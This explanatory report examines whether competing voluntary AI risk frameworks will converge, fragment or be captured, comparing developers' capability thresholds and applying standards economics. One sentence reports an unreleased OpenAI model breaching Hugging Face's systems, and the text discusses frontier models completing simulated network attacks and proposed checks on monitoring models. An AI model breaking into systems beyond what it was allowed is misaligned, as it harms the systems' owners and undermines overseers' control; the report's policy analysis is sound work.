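# Will Competing Voluntary AI Risk Frameworks Converge, Fragment or Be Captured?

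## Which AI risk frameworks compete, and what would convergence, fragmentation and capture look like?

An AI risk framework is a published set of practices for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of artificial intelligence. Governments, international committees, industry groups and AI developers have written many of them, most since 2023, and a company that builds or uses AI can largely choose which ones to follow. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) listed twenty initiatives for governing AI, only three of them under the heading of binding law, and described the whole as a "mosaic". President Trump rescinded one of the twenty, a 2023 executive order, in January 2025, and the White House introduced two voluntary schemes in 2026.

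The frameworks compete for the time and money of firms that might adopt them, and for recognition from regulators, customers and insurers, who would like to point to one document as evidence of good conduct. Many firms follow several frameworks at once, a practice called stacking.

### The main frameworks

TechTarget's *Compare AI risk management frameworks from NIST and beyond* identifies the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the one organisations use most often in planning AI systems. NIST, a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards, released the framework on 26 January 2023 after workshops and public comment on several drafts, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. It is intended for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, deploy or use AI.

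NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) has four parts, called functions. "Govern" covers who in the organisation answers for AI risk, and under what policies. "Map" means identifying what a system is for and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing the system and tracking the results, and "manage" means acting on them. A hospital that wants software to rank emergency patients would name a responsible executive, list the patients whom a wrong ranking could hurt, check the error rate for each group, and then decide whether to use the software and when to switch it off. Governing applies across the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life. NIST sets no error rate that the hospital's software must beat, so an outside assessor would have no pass mark to apply, and NIST issues no certificates.

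NIST has since extended the framework. In July 2024 it published a companion document on generative AI, which has twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). In April 2026 it outlined another for operators of critical infrastructure. It is also revising the original framework, partly in response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

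ISO/IEC 42001 is the main rival to NIST's framework among ordinary companies. Two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published it in December 2023 for any organisation that provides or uses AI. It is a standard, meaning a framework that a recognised body writes under set procedures, often precisely enough for someone to check. It sets requirements for the policies, governance rules and incident procedures through which a firm controls its AI, together called a management system. Firms can obtain certification, a statement by an outside assessor that they meet the standard. The certificate covers how a firm manages its AI, so two certified hospitals could accept quite different error rates in the same patient-ranking software, provided each had a documented process for deciding what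 rate to accept.

Frontier safety frameworks have a narrower purpose. Each is a leading AI developer's own policy, and it sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Under a typical policy, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the developer must guard the model's files more closely and block such requests before release. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed commitments that included publishing safety protocols of this sort, though Csernatoni notes that the commitments are non-binding. Each developer writes its policy for itself, so it can also amend it, and there is no certificate for following it.

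The European Union also has a code for developers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025 as a practical way to meet those duties. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover all such providers, while the safety and security chapter covers only the makers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's AI Office supervises signatories, but nobody certifies them.

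The last of the established frameworks is a system for public reporting. In 2023 the G7, a group of large democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. It then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, for a way to report on it. According to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), the OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025, and 25 reports appeared that year. A simpler version 2.0, open to a wider range of organisations, drew 31 reports between June and September 2026. Participants answer questions under seven themes, including risk evaluation, information security and incident management, and their answers are public. They receive no certificate.

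The newest competing frameworks come from Washington. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The Accord is one page long. Its signatories promise internal controls, routine stress tests and independent evaluators, according to Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House had already prepared a separate framework for developers who agree to let the government vet new models before release. It does not plan to publish that framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

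The frameworks compete in two separate groups. In the first, NIST and ISO address every organisation involved with AI, while sector schemes such as the Cyber Risk Institute's framework for banks and insurers cover particular industries. In the second, the frontier safety frameworks, the European code and the White House schemes address a handful of developers. The G7 framework began among developers and now spans both groups. Rules for a hospital that uses AI could be settled while rules for the model behind its software remain in dispute, or the reverse.

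### What "voluntary" means

People describe nearly all of these documents as voluntary, and the word covers three legal situations.

Often no law backs the framework. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes President Trump calling the Accord "morally binding". A signatory that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the tougher rules vaguely suggested in the text. The G7 reports are voluntary in the same sense.

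Elsewhere, a law rewards firms for following a voluntary framework. Colorado's original AI Act offered an affirmative defence based on NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Such a defence can defeat a claim even if the alleged facts are true. The state repealed and replaced the act in 2026, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. The European code works similarly, because a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act but has to find and defend its own way of doing so.

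A third group of laws requires firms to have a framework but lets them decide its content. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write and publish a framework, but they choose their own thresholds.

A framework's role can change without any change in its text, as NIST's did in Colorado. This matters for prediction because a firm that adopts a framework for reputation can drop it when it becomes unfashionable, while a firm that relies on it for legal protection has a reason to keep its paperwork in order.

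### Words, measurements and checking

Two frameworks can agree in one respect and differ completely in another, so it helps to separate three layers.

The top layer is wording: the definitions, the headings and the list of risks. Agreement here is easy and already common. NIST, for instance, adapted its definition of an AI system from OECD and ISO texts, and it publishes crosswalks, tables that show which parts of its framework correspond to which parts of another. Wording can also diverge while practice stays the same. A presidential order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order leaves the existing legal definitions unchanged for now, so compliance officers have new vocabulary to reconcile but no new duty.

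Frameworks that use the same words can still differ in which test a firm runs, under what conditions, and what result obliges it to act. Suppose two developers promise, in identical words, extra safeguards for any model that gives "meaningful help" to a would-be maker of biological weapons. One gives the model a written virology exam. The other asks untrained volunteers to carry out laboratory steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compares how far they get. The same model could cross one developer's threshold but not the other's.

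Checking is the bottom layer. It covers who verifies a firm's claims, what access that person has, who pays, and who learns the result. The frameworks differ most visibly here. An assessor inspects a firm that seeks ISO certification, the AI Office supervises signatories of the European code, and a firm can follow NIST's guidance without any inspection. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the Accord's signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The firms will therefore appoint the auditors before settling the standards the auditors are to apply.

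The three possible outcomes would look different at each layer. Convergence means that rival frameworks come to require the same things, measured the same way, even if no one merges them. Fragmentation means that they stay so different that a firm's meeting one is little evidence that it meets another. Capture means that firms steer the content or enforcement of the rules that govern them toward their own interests and away from the public's.

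| | Words | Measurements and thresholds | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Drafters share definitions, and crosswalks leave few gaps | A test result that satisfies one framework satisfies the others | Assessors and regulators accept each other's findings |
| Fragmentation | The same term covers different risks or systems | The same model passes under one framework and fails under another | A firm needs a fresh assessment for each framework |
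| Capture | Definitions leave out harms that would be costly for the leading firms to address | Thresholds sit where those firms already stand, or rise as their models approach | The firm picks and pays its assessor, and can keep a bad result private |

The signs of capture are weaker evidence than the signs of convergence or fragmentation. A threshold that matches current practice may be a good one, since the leading firms know a great deal about their own models. Companies also pay for their own assessments in many industries that work tolerably well. Establishing capture requires some evidence of what the public would otherwise have got, such as an earlier draft with a stricter clause or an independent test that contradicts the official one.

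That evidence is hard to get when a framework is secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's model-review framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and an official said the administration was engaging with "many more" companies. Firms under review commonly give input, and there can be good security reasons to keep test details secret. But outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final text, or either with the European code, so they cannot tell whether the companies' comments improved the framework or weakened it.

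These outcomes can overlap. Six rivals signed the same Accord in September, so they have converged at least in wording. If the January standards turn out to describe what all six already do, and the auditors report only to their clients, the Accord will be both a single agreed framework and a captured one. Fragmentation can also contribute to capture, because a crowded field allows forum shopping, in which a firm chooses the standards body or assessor most likely to approve it. Csernatoni warned in 2024 both that companies could "pick and choose which guidelines to follow" and that influential players might come to dominate the rule-making.

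### Why accounting, product safety and cybersecurity are the comparisons

AI frameworks are too new to show much about how such contests end, so the evidence has to come from older fields. Accounting has had the longest deliberate attempt to merge two sets of rules, and because companies publish the resulting figures, outsiders can see whether two companies that use the same words are measuring the same thing. Product safety is relevant to how compliance is checked, because private laboratories have long competed to test goods for the manufacturers who pay them. Cybersecurity is the closest parallel, since NIST and ISO compete there too, NIST with a voluntary framework and ISO with a certifiable standard. TechTarget notes that ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar structure to ISO's information security standard.

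The comparison needs adjusting for two features of AI. The first is the small number of frontier developers. Six companies signed the Accord. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 in agreeing to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Any major set of accounting rules covers thousands of listed companies, few of which could influence the rules alone. Six companies can negotiate directly, which should speed convergence, but each company's refusal matters far more, and an auditor with only six possible clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them. This applies to frontier developers, while the hospitals, banks and retailers that use NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 look much more like the firms in the older cases.

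AI also changes faster than committees usually work. The OECD revised the G7 reporting framework fifteen months after launching it, partly because AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had spread. NIST added a supplement on generative AI eighteen months after the first version of its framework. A test that separates safe from dangerous models one year may be of little use the next, so drafters who align the thresholds of two frameworks have to keep realigning them. Each revision gives drafters a chance to close a gap with a rival framework, and gives the firms under the rules another chance to lobby.

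## How much do the AI frameworks already agree?

The frameworks agree widely on which topics to cover but much less on what to measure. Management frameworks such as NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap heavily, partly because they let firms set their own numerical limits. The leading developers also describe danger in similar words, but a capability that requires OpenAI to add safeguards against cyberattacks may create no written duty for Anthropic. Researchers have started to design shared tests for capability thresholds, with uneven success, and OpenAI has proposed a common way to measure models' general progress.

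### Management frameworks

The usual tool for comparing management frameworks is the crosswalk. West, Hubbard and Friedman produced one for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, sorting the contents of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme under NIST's four functions. They found significant common ground in how the frameworks approach risk, and concluded that the three complement each other because together they offer guidance, system testing and formal certification.

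A crosswalk shows that two frameworks cover the same topic, but it's a poor guide to how strictly they cover it. For instance, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both cover testing, but neither sets a pass mark. If a crosswalk makes it easy enough for firms to use both frameworks, it may even reduce the pressure to merge them.

Comparing frameworks by NIST's functions also hides whatever NIST left out. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the OECD's AI Principles refer to the OECD's standards on responsible business conduct, while the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework refer neither to those nor to the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights. Under the UN principles, a company judges the severity of a harm by how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether it can be put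 right. A firm that follows only NIST's framework has to choose its own method, so two firms with equally good NIST paperwork could rank the same harms in opposite orders. The paper's five writers, four of whom worked at Google, drew the point from professional experience rather than a systematic count.

The number of AI standards is a weak guide to how much they disagree. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by the Alan Turing Institute. ISO and IEC's joint work, the engineering association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union each accounted for more than 50. The hub lists some successive versions of a standard separately, so the true total is lower. Schiff sorted the entries by domain, topic, type and issuing body, which shows how much a compliance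 team has to search through but not how often two standards conflict. He also cites a 2010 study that found more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop, which can coexist because most of them deal with different parts.

Schiff distinguishes process standards, which oblige a firm to follow a procedure such as an impact assessment, from outcome standards, which set a target that the system has to meet. NIST's framework is a process standard. The ISO/IEC technical reports on bias and robustness come closer to outcome standards, but they often don't set precise numerical limits. Terms such as transparency also have several meanings, so one firm might satisfy a transparency requirement by telling users that they are talking to a machine, and another by publishing audit reports.

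The G7's Hiroshima reports may provide evidence of practice. According to *Inside AI risk management*, several questions in version 2.0 combine tick-box answers with free text, so a reader can count the organisations that report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it receives by 15 January 2027, but the organisations describe themselves, so the analysis will compare what they claim to do.

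### What the developers' policies have in common

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve published safety policies in December 2025. All twelve included some mechanism for accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, nine specified how often to run evaluations, and eight gave conditions for halting development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites these counts along with METR's caution that each policy reflects a distinct approach.

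The counts record only whether a provision exists, so a policy with one vague threshold scores the same as a policy with several precise ones. They do show that a quarter of the policies had no capability thresholds, although the commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024 call for them.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO's risk management standards. The comparison is qualitative, so it gives no percentage of overlap. The frameworks shared a basic outline of naming severe risks, testing for them, and tying the results to safeguards and release decisions. They differed on who makes those decisions and when outside experts become involved.

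The largest gap Ziosi and colleagues found was between thresholds and risk. Mature industries define the level of risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. AI developers usually describe a dangerous capability in words and seldom state the probability of harm it corresponds to. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company's top level for biology represents the same danger as its top level for cyberattacks, let alone whether it matches a rival's.

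ISO's standards have their own gaps. The general ones don't explicitly address serious incident reporting, which some developers include, and they rarely include stress tests by outsiders. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years. Its definition of risk varies between standards. ISO 31000, its general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while its medical device standard defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A missed sales target would count only under the first definition.

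Developers also measure danger from different starting points. OpenAI's framework uses "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what is already available, so a rival's release of a powerful model can lower the risk that OpenAI assigns to its own next model, even if OpenAI's model hasn't changed.

### One capability, different thresholds

The table paraphrases the threshold wording that Anterola and colleagues collected from the three main developers. It covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of early 2026, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

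| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold since February 2026 | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale. Critical: attacks well-defended systems without human guidance |
| Biological weapons, lower level | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 |
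| Biological weapons, upper level | Significant help towards weapons far worse than past catastrophes | None published | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself |
| Automated AI research | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | AI progress accelerates substantially | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |

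On cyberattacks, OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's also depends on how much damage the model would add. A model that can break into a reasonably well-defended company network by itself crosses OpenAI's High threshold as soon as tests confirm the ability. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, assessors also have to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with the model than without generative AI. If attackers already had other tools that worked nearly as well, the added damage could fall short of "severe scale", and the model would stay below the threshold.

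Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed the ability to automate sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk and left the exact threshold for later. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without setting one, though the company kept testing its models for cyber skills.

Two releases in April 2026 showed the difference. In a test on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. No earlier model in the comparison had finished it. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, started a restricted-access programme and published its results. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered nothing under it. With so few attempts, the two models' scores could differ by chance, but the companies' formal duties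 differed because their policies did. Anthropic could still restrict a model without a written rule, but if it later relaxed those restrictions, outsiders would have no published commitment to hold it to.

The companies' frameworks matched most closely at OpenAI's High level, which an OpenAI model has since passed. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, based on internal tests and expert judgement, the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to its *Path to Astra*. In July, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a level equivalent to Critical.

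OpenAI's own documents list different risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, but neither is among the three categories of capability tracked in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after another unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

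The biology thresholds have the reverse problem. Their wording is similar, but nobody has established that they refer to the same thing. Anthropic has treated its lower threshold as crossed since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year, both as a precaution. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Gemini may have been less capable in biology, or Google DeepMind may have set a stricter standard of proof, and the published classifications don't show which. In the document that accompanied Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" cross its upper biology threshold on a literal reading. It judged that this reading missed the danger it had in mind, and signalled that it would probably revise the text.

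### Converting the thresholds into harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to put the companies' thresholds on one scale. Their aim was a common floor, a minimum requirement with a shared way of measuring it, which any company could exceed. For cyberattacks they start from expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from each success. They compare the harm with and without AI, add up the differences over all types of attack, and multiply by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access over the internet has a factor of 1. A model that anyone can download and modify has a factor of 2.

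For ransomware against large companies, for example, the model assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, with half succeeding at $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It then assumes that a publicly available AI model as capable as Mythos Preview would prompt 5,000 more attempts, 60% of them successful, adding $12 billion. This counts only the new attempts. If the existing attackers' success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, the addition would be $32 billion.

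Across ten types of attack, total exposure with public access is $67.9 billion a year. It falls to $39.3 billion with safety filters and to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers have access. Anterola and colleagues use a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. To get below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access total.

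Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They chose the figures for the ten attack types so that the baseline would add up to an outside estimate of annual cybercrime damage, which is $500 billion with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The release factors are their own judgement. Two ways of estimating the success rate of an attack on a company network give 60% and 8%. The total also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. California's $1 billion benchmark is an awkward fit because it applies to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small ones.

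By the formula, a model that had never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion under public access, nearly three-quarters of the figure for Mythos Preview, because most of the total comes from phishing and other simple fraud. A $1 billion limit would therefore include models well below any company's cyber threshold. The formula is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model than for deciding which models are dangerous.

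### Where a common floor is possible

The proposed cyber floor therefore rests on the network test, and Anterola and colleagues say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once its success rate on the full attack was distinguishable from zero. Each attempt would have the same budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, because models get further with more tokens. Higher levels would cover finding new software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets.

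Anterola and colleagues wanted to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the floor, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero. But the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose has a lower end above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one success is enough to trigger the floor. The chance of triggering it therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of triggering it in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues do ask for the number of attempts to be fixed in advance, and a stricter rule could require the lower end to exceed some small percentage.

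They could not set a floor for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. AI already helps a good deal with planning. But improving a stage that succeeds half the time can at most double the overall chance of success, while improving one that succeeds one time in a hundred could multiply it by up to a hundred. Success is rare at the physical stages, such as obtaining materials and delivering a weapon, where there is little evidence about AI's effect.

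Existing tests give conflicting results. On a written virology exam, leading models score about 52%, against 22% for experts. In a 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND, attack plans from teams with AI help were not statistically significantly more viable than those from teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, people with access to Claude Opus 4.5 wrote protocols that scored 1.97 times as high as those of people without it, just under the company's warning level of 2. The next version was slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, and outsiders cannot replicate them.

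Cyber researchers can check their estimates against decades of recorded attacks, but sophisticated modern biological attacks are too rare to provide a comparable record. Anterola and colleagues expect any floor to depend on structured expert judgement. They also found no biology test that covers the whole sequence, that several companies accept, and that models haven't mastered. Their provisional design would respond to a rise in the chance of success at the physical stages. It targets pandemic-scale disasters, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

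Automated AI research, where a model speeds up the development of its successors, was the easiest case. No one has to estimate harm, because the companies' thresholds all concern the speed of progress. If normal progress adds r points a year to some score, Anthropic's doubling, kept up for a year, adds an extra r. OpenAI's fivefold rate adds an extra 4r a year, or r/3 a month, so it reaches the same extra progress in three months. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a floor of five times the normal rate for at least three months, assuming that OpenAI's "several months" means three. Google DeepMind's wording fits mainly because it leaves "substantially" undefined.

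They applied the floor to Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's best score had risen from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. That was about 2.7 times the baseline rate of 16.4 from 2024, well short of five times. Anthropic selected the benchmarks itself.

The same result shows that the floor would miss some slower but larger gains. A company progressing at 2.7 times the normal rate for a full year would gain an extra 1.7 years' worth of progress without ever crossing the floor, whereas five times the rate for three months gives only one extra year's worth. The slower gain would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, though that threshold also depends on whether automation plausibly caused the speed-up.

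Verification is further behind than measurement. An outside tester with access to a model can already run the simulated attack. Claims about restricted access are harder to verify, because an auditor would need data on how often false identities pass customer checks, how often users bypass the safeguards, and how well the company protects its model files. Anterola and colleagues judge that the cyber floor can be partly verified now but not enforced, because no law requires companies to meet a shared minimum. SB 53, for example, penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

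### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

The companies have called for more agreement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for harmonised frameworks on transparency and accountability, and Google DeepMind's framework acknowledges that its safeguards protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would change as confidence in safety grew, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each limit before going on. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

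OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 4 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. OpenAI published its own scores over time to help establish a shared measure.

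Perplexity gives a single number for any language model, and it doesn't max out as an exam does when models start to answer every question. But a developer can lower its model's score by training on text that resembles the test, and models divide text into pieces differently, so a fair comparison needs the same undisclosed passages and a common unit. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, can also make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity could therefore help developers to compare the general progress of their models, but it would not replace a direct test of dangerous abilities. A binding limit on perplexity would also constrain a developer less if it relied more heavily on reinforcement learning.

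## Why do rival standards merge or stay apart?

OpenAI's proposal for a shared yardstick will succeed only if rival developers gain more by adopting it than by keeping their own measures. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, mainly for products such as telephones and video recorders, which are more useful when they are compatible with other people's. Sharing a safety standard brings a similar but weaker benefit. The founders, staff and supporters of standards organisations can also keep two standards apart, even when a merger would make economic sense.

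### Network effects and tipping

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each owner as other people buy it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described several sources of this effect. A telephone is more useful when there are more people to call. A computer is more useful when many people own the same kind, because programmers then write more software for it. A common make of car is easier to own because more mechanics know how to repair it. A network includes everyone whose products work together, so two brands that share a standard form one network.

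In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer values a product at r + v(y), where r is the buyer's liking for the product itself and v(y) is the value added by a network of size y. Buyers have to choose before they know how large each network will be, so they rely on their expectations. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. Several sellers could have shared the market with the same costs and tastes if buyers had expected something different.

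In the model, a firm with a large network or a strong reputation tends to oppose compatibility, because rivals' customers could then use the network that had attracted buyers to the firm. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. Firms as a group gain less from compatibility than society does.

Once one network is far enough ahead, it can quickly win nearly all new users and start to draw existing users from its rivals, according to White (2002) in *Globalized Securities Markets and Accounting*. People who invested in the losing system then have to write off their investment. White expects strong pressure towards one system when network benefits are large and the systems differ little, and much less pressure when the benefits are modest and users want different things.

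Existing users can delay a market's move to a single standard. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that the first people to adopt a new standard suffer most from incompatibility, because few others have switched yet. Everyone may therefore stay with an old standard even if most would prefer to switch together. People may also switch too readily, because those who adopt the new standard may ignore the harm to those left on the old one.

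Some economists think their colleagues have overused these ideas. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many network effects without loss to society. Much of the dispute is over whether markets pick the wrong winner, with the QWERTY keyboard as the usual example. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) points out that it is hard to find an experiment that would settle it. For AI frameworks, the more pressing possibility is that no single framework becomes the standard.

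Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways for rivals to reach compatibility. The rivals can compete in the market, negotiate in a committee, follow a powerful player such as a large customer or a government, or keep separate standards and rely on converters. Theory suggests committees reach agreement more often, while market contests produce a winner sooner. Makers of 56K modems ended their contest with a compromise that combined elements of both designs. Film studios helped decide the contest between Blu-ray and HD-DVD.

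Committees move slowly when each member has a favourite. Suppose two AI developers would both do better with one shared test for dangerous capabilities than with two, but each would gain more if the shared test were its own. Whichever test they shared, neither firm would want to abandon it alone. The more each firm gains from having its own test chosen, the harder it will push for it. The six signatories of the White House Accord fit this description quite well. The hospitals and banks that use NIST's framework are too numerous to bargain with each other, so they have to watch what others adopt.

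Several standards can also coexist in a field without competing. Engineers conceived Bluetooth as a standard for home networks, but it lost that market to Wi-Fi and found a use in headsets and keyboards. Farrell and Simcoe borrow the term "standards swarms" for fields where demand for variety outweighs network effects.

### Why safety standards have a weaker pull

Two firms with different safety certificates can still trade, whereas a plug is useless if it doesn't fit the socket. A hospital certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can buy software from a supplier that follows NIST's framework, and the software will work just as well. Any benefit from matching comes from outsiders who need to judge how well the firms manage risk, such as customers choosing a supplier, insurers setting a premium, and courts deciding whether a firm took reasonable care. Each of them has to learn what a certificate means,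 and learning one takes less effort than learning five.

White analysed company accounts in much the same way. A company that adopts an accounting system helps the other companies that use it only indirectly. It gives accountants and investors one more reason to learn the system, which later makes it easier for those other companies to hire an accountant or raise money. White calls this a one-way network and puts electricity supply and credit cards in the same class.

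The work of comparing systems grows quickly as their number rises. With n systems there are (n² − n)/2 pairs, so four systems require 6 comparisons and six require 15. The twelve developers' policies that METR compared form 66 pairs. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, by Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), reports that firms don't know which AI principles, frameworks and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check them.

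But a common system fits each user less well than one designed for its circumstances. White expects this trade-off to leave one or a few systems among companies that the same investors compare. By that reasoning, standards can coexist when different people rely on them. A bank's customers don't need to compare its AI controls with a hospital's, so there would be little pressure for a banking scheme and a medical one to merge.

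Outsiders can also push standards together only if they are selective about which ones they accept. Colorado's original AI Act accepted either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence, so firms had a reason to adopt one of them but not to settle on the same one.

White warns that if auditors and courts apply a single system differently from place to place, it is really several systems under one name. A formal merger would then save outsiders much less work than it appeared to.

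### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a software firm has to choose between certificates A and B. Certificate B suits its existing procedures better, an advantage the firm values at 10. The firm also gains 30 times the share of buyers who accept its certificate, so it would gain 30 if every buyer did. For now, each buyer accepts only one of the two.

If a is the share of buyers who accept A, the firm's total is 30a with certificate A and 10 + 30(1 − a) with certificate B. The totals are equal when 60a = 40, so the firm switches to A once A's share passes two thirds. A second firm that prefers A by the same amount would keep it until A's share fell below one third. Between those points, each firm keeps the certificate it prefers. Above two thirds, firms that prefer B start switching to A. Buyers then see more A certificates and have more reason to learn what they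 mean, so A's share rises further.

Now suppose that someone publishes a crosswalk, and buyers start to give half credit for the other certificate. The totals become 30a + 15(1 − a) with A, and 10 + 30(1 − a) + 15a with B. The firm now switches only when A's share passes five sixths. More generally, the tipping share is

a* = 1/2 + F / (2G(1 − c))

where F is the value of the better fit, G is the gain from full acceptance, and c is the credit that buyers give for the other certificate. In this example, if the credit reaches two thirds, the firm has no reason to switch even when every buyer prefers A.

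The crosswalk also changes who would support a merger. The table assumes that buyers split equally between A and B and that half the firms prefer each.

| | No crosswalk | Half credit |
|---|---|---|
| A's share at which a firm that prefers B switches | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Each firm's total while both certificates survive | 25 | 32.5 |
| Total for a firm that prefers B if everyone moves to A | 30 | 30 |
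| Total for a firm that prefers A if everyone moves to A | 40 | 40 |

Without a crosswalk, even the firms that prefer B would gain from a general move to A, because they would get 30 instead of 25. With one, they would lose 2.5 from the move and have good reason to resist it, although the average across all firms would still rise, to 35. The crosswalk therefore helps every firm immediately but removes half the support for a merger that would help them more on average.

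Stacking, where a firm keeps working to B but also buys an A certificate, has a similar effect. The firm reaches every buyer, for a total of 40 minus the cost of the second certificate. If that cost is below 10, the firm never has a reason to give up B. A good crosswalk can lower the cost by letting the firm use the same evidence for both standards.

### Who gains from converters

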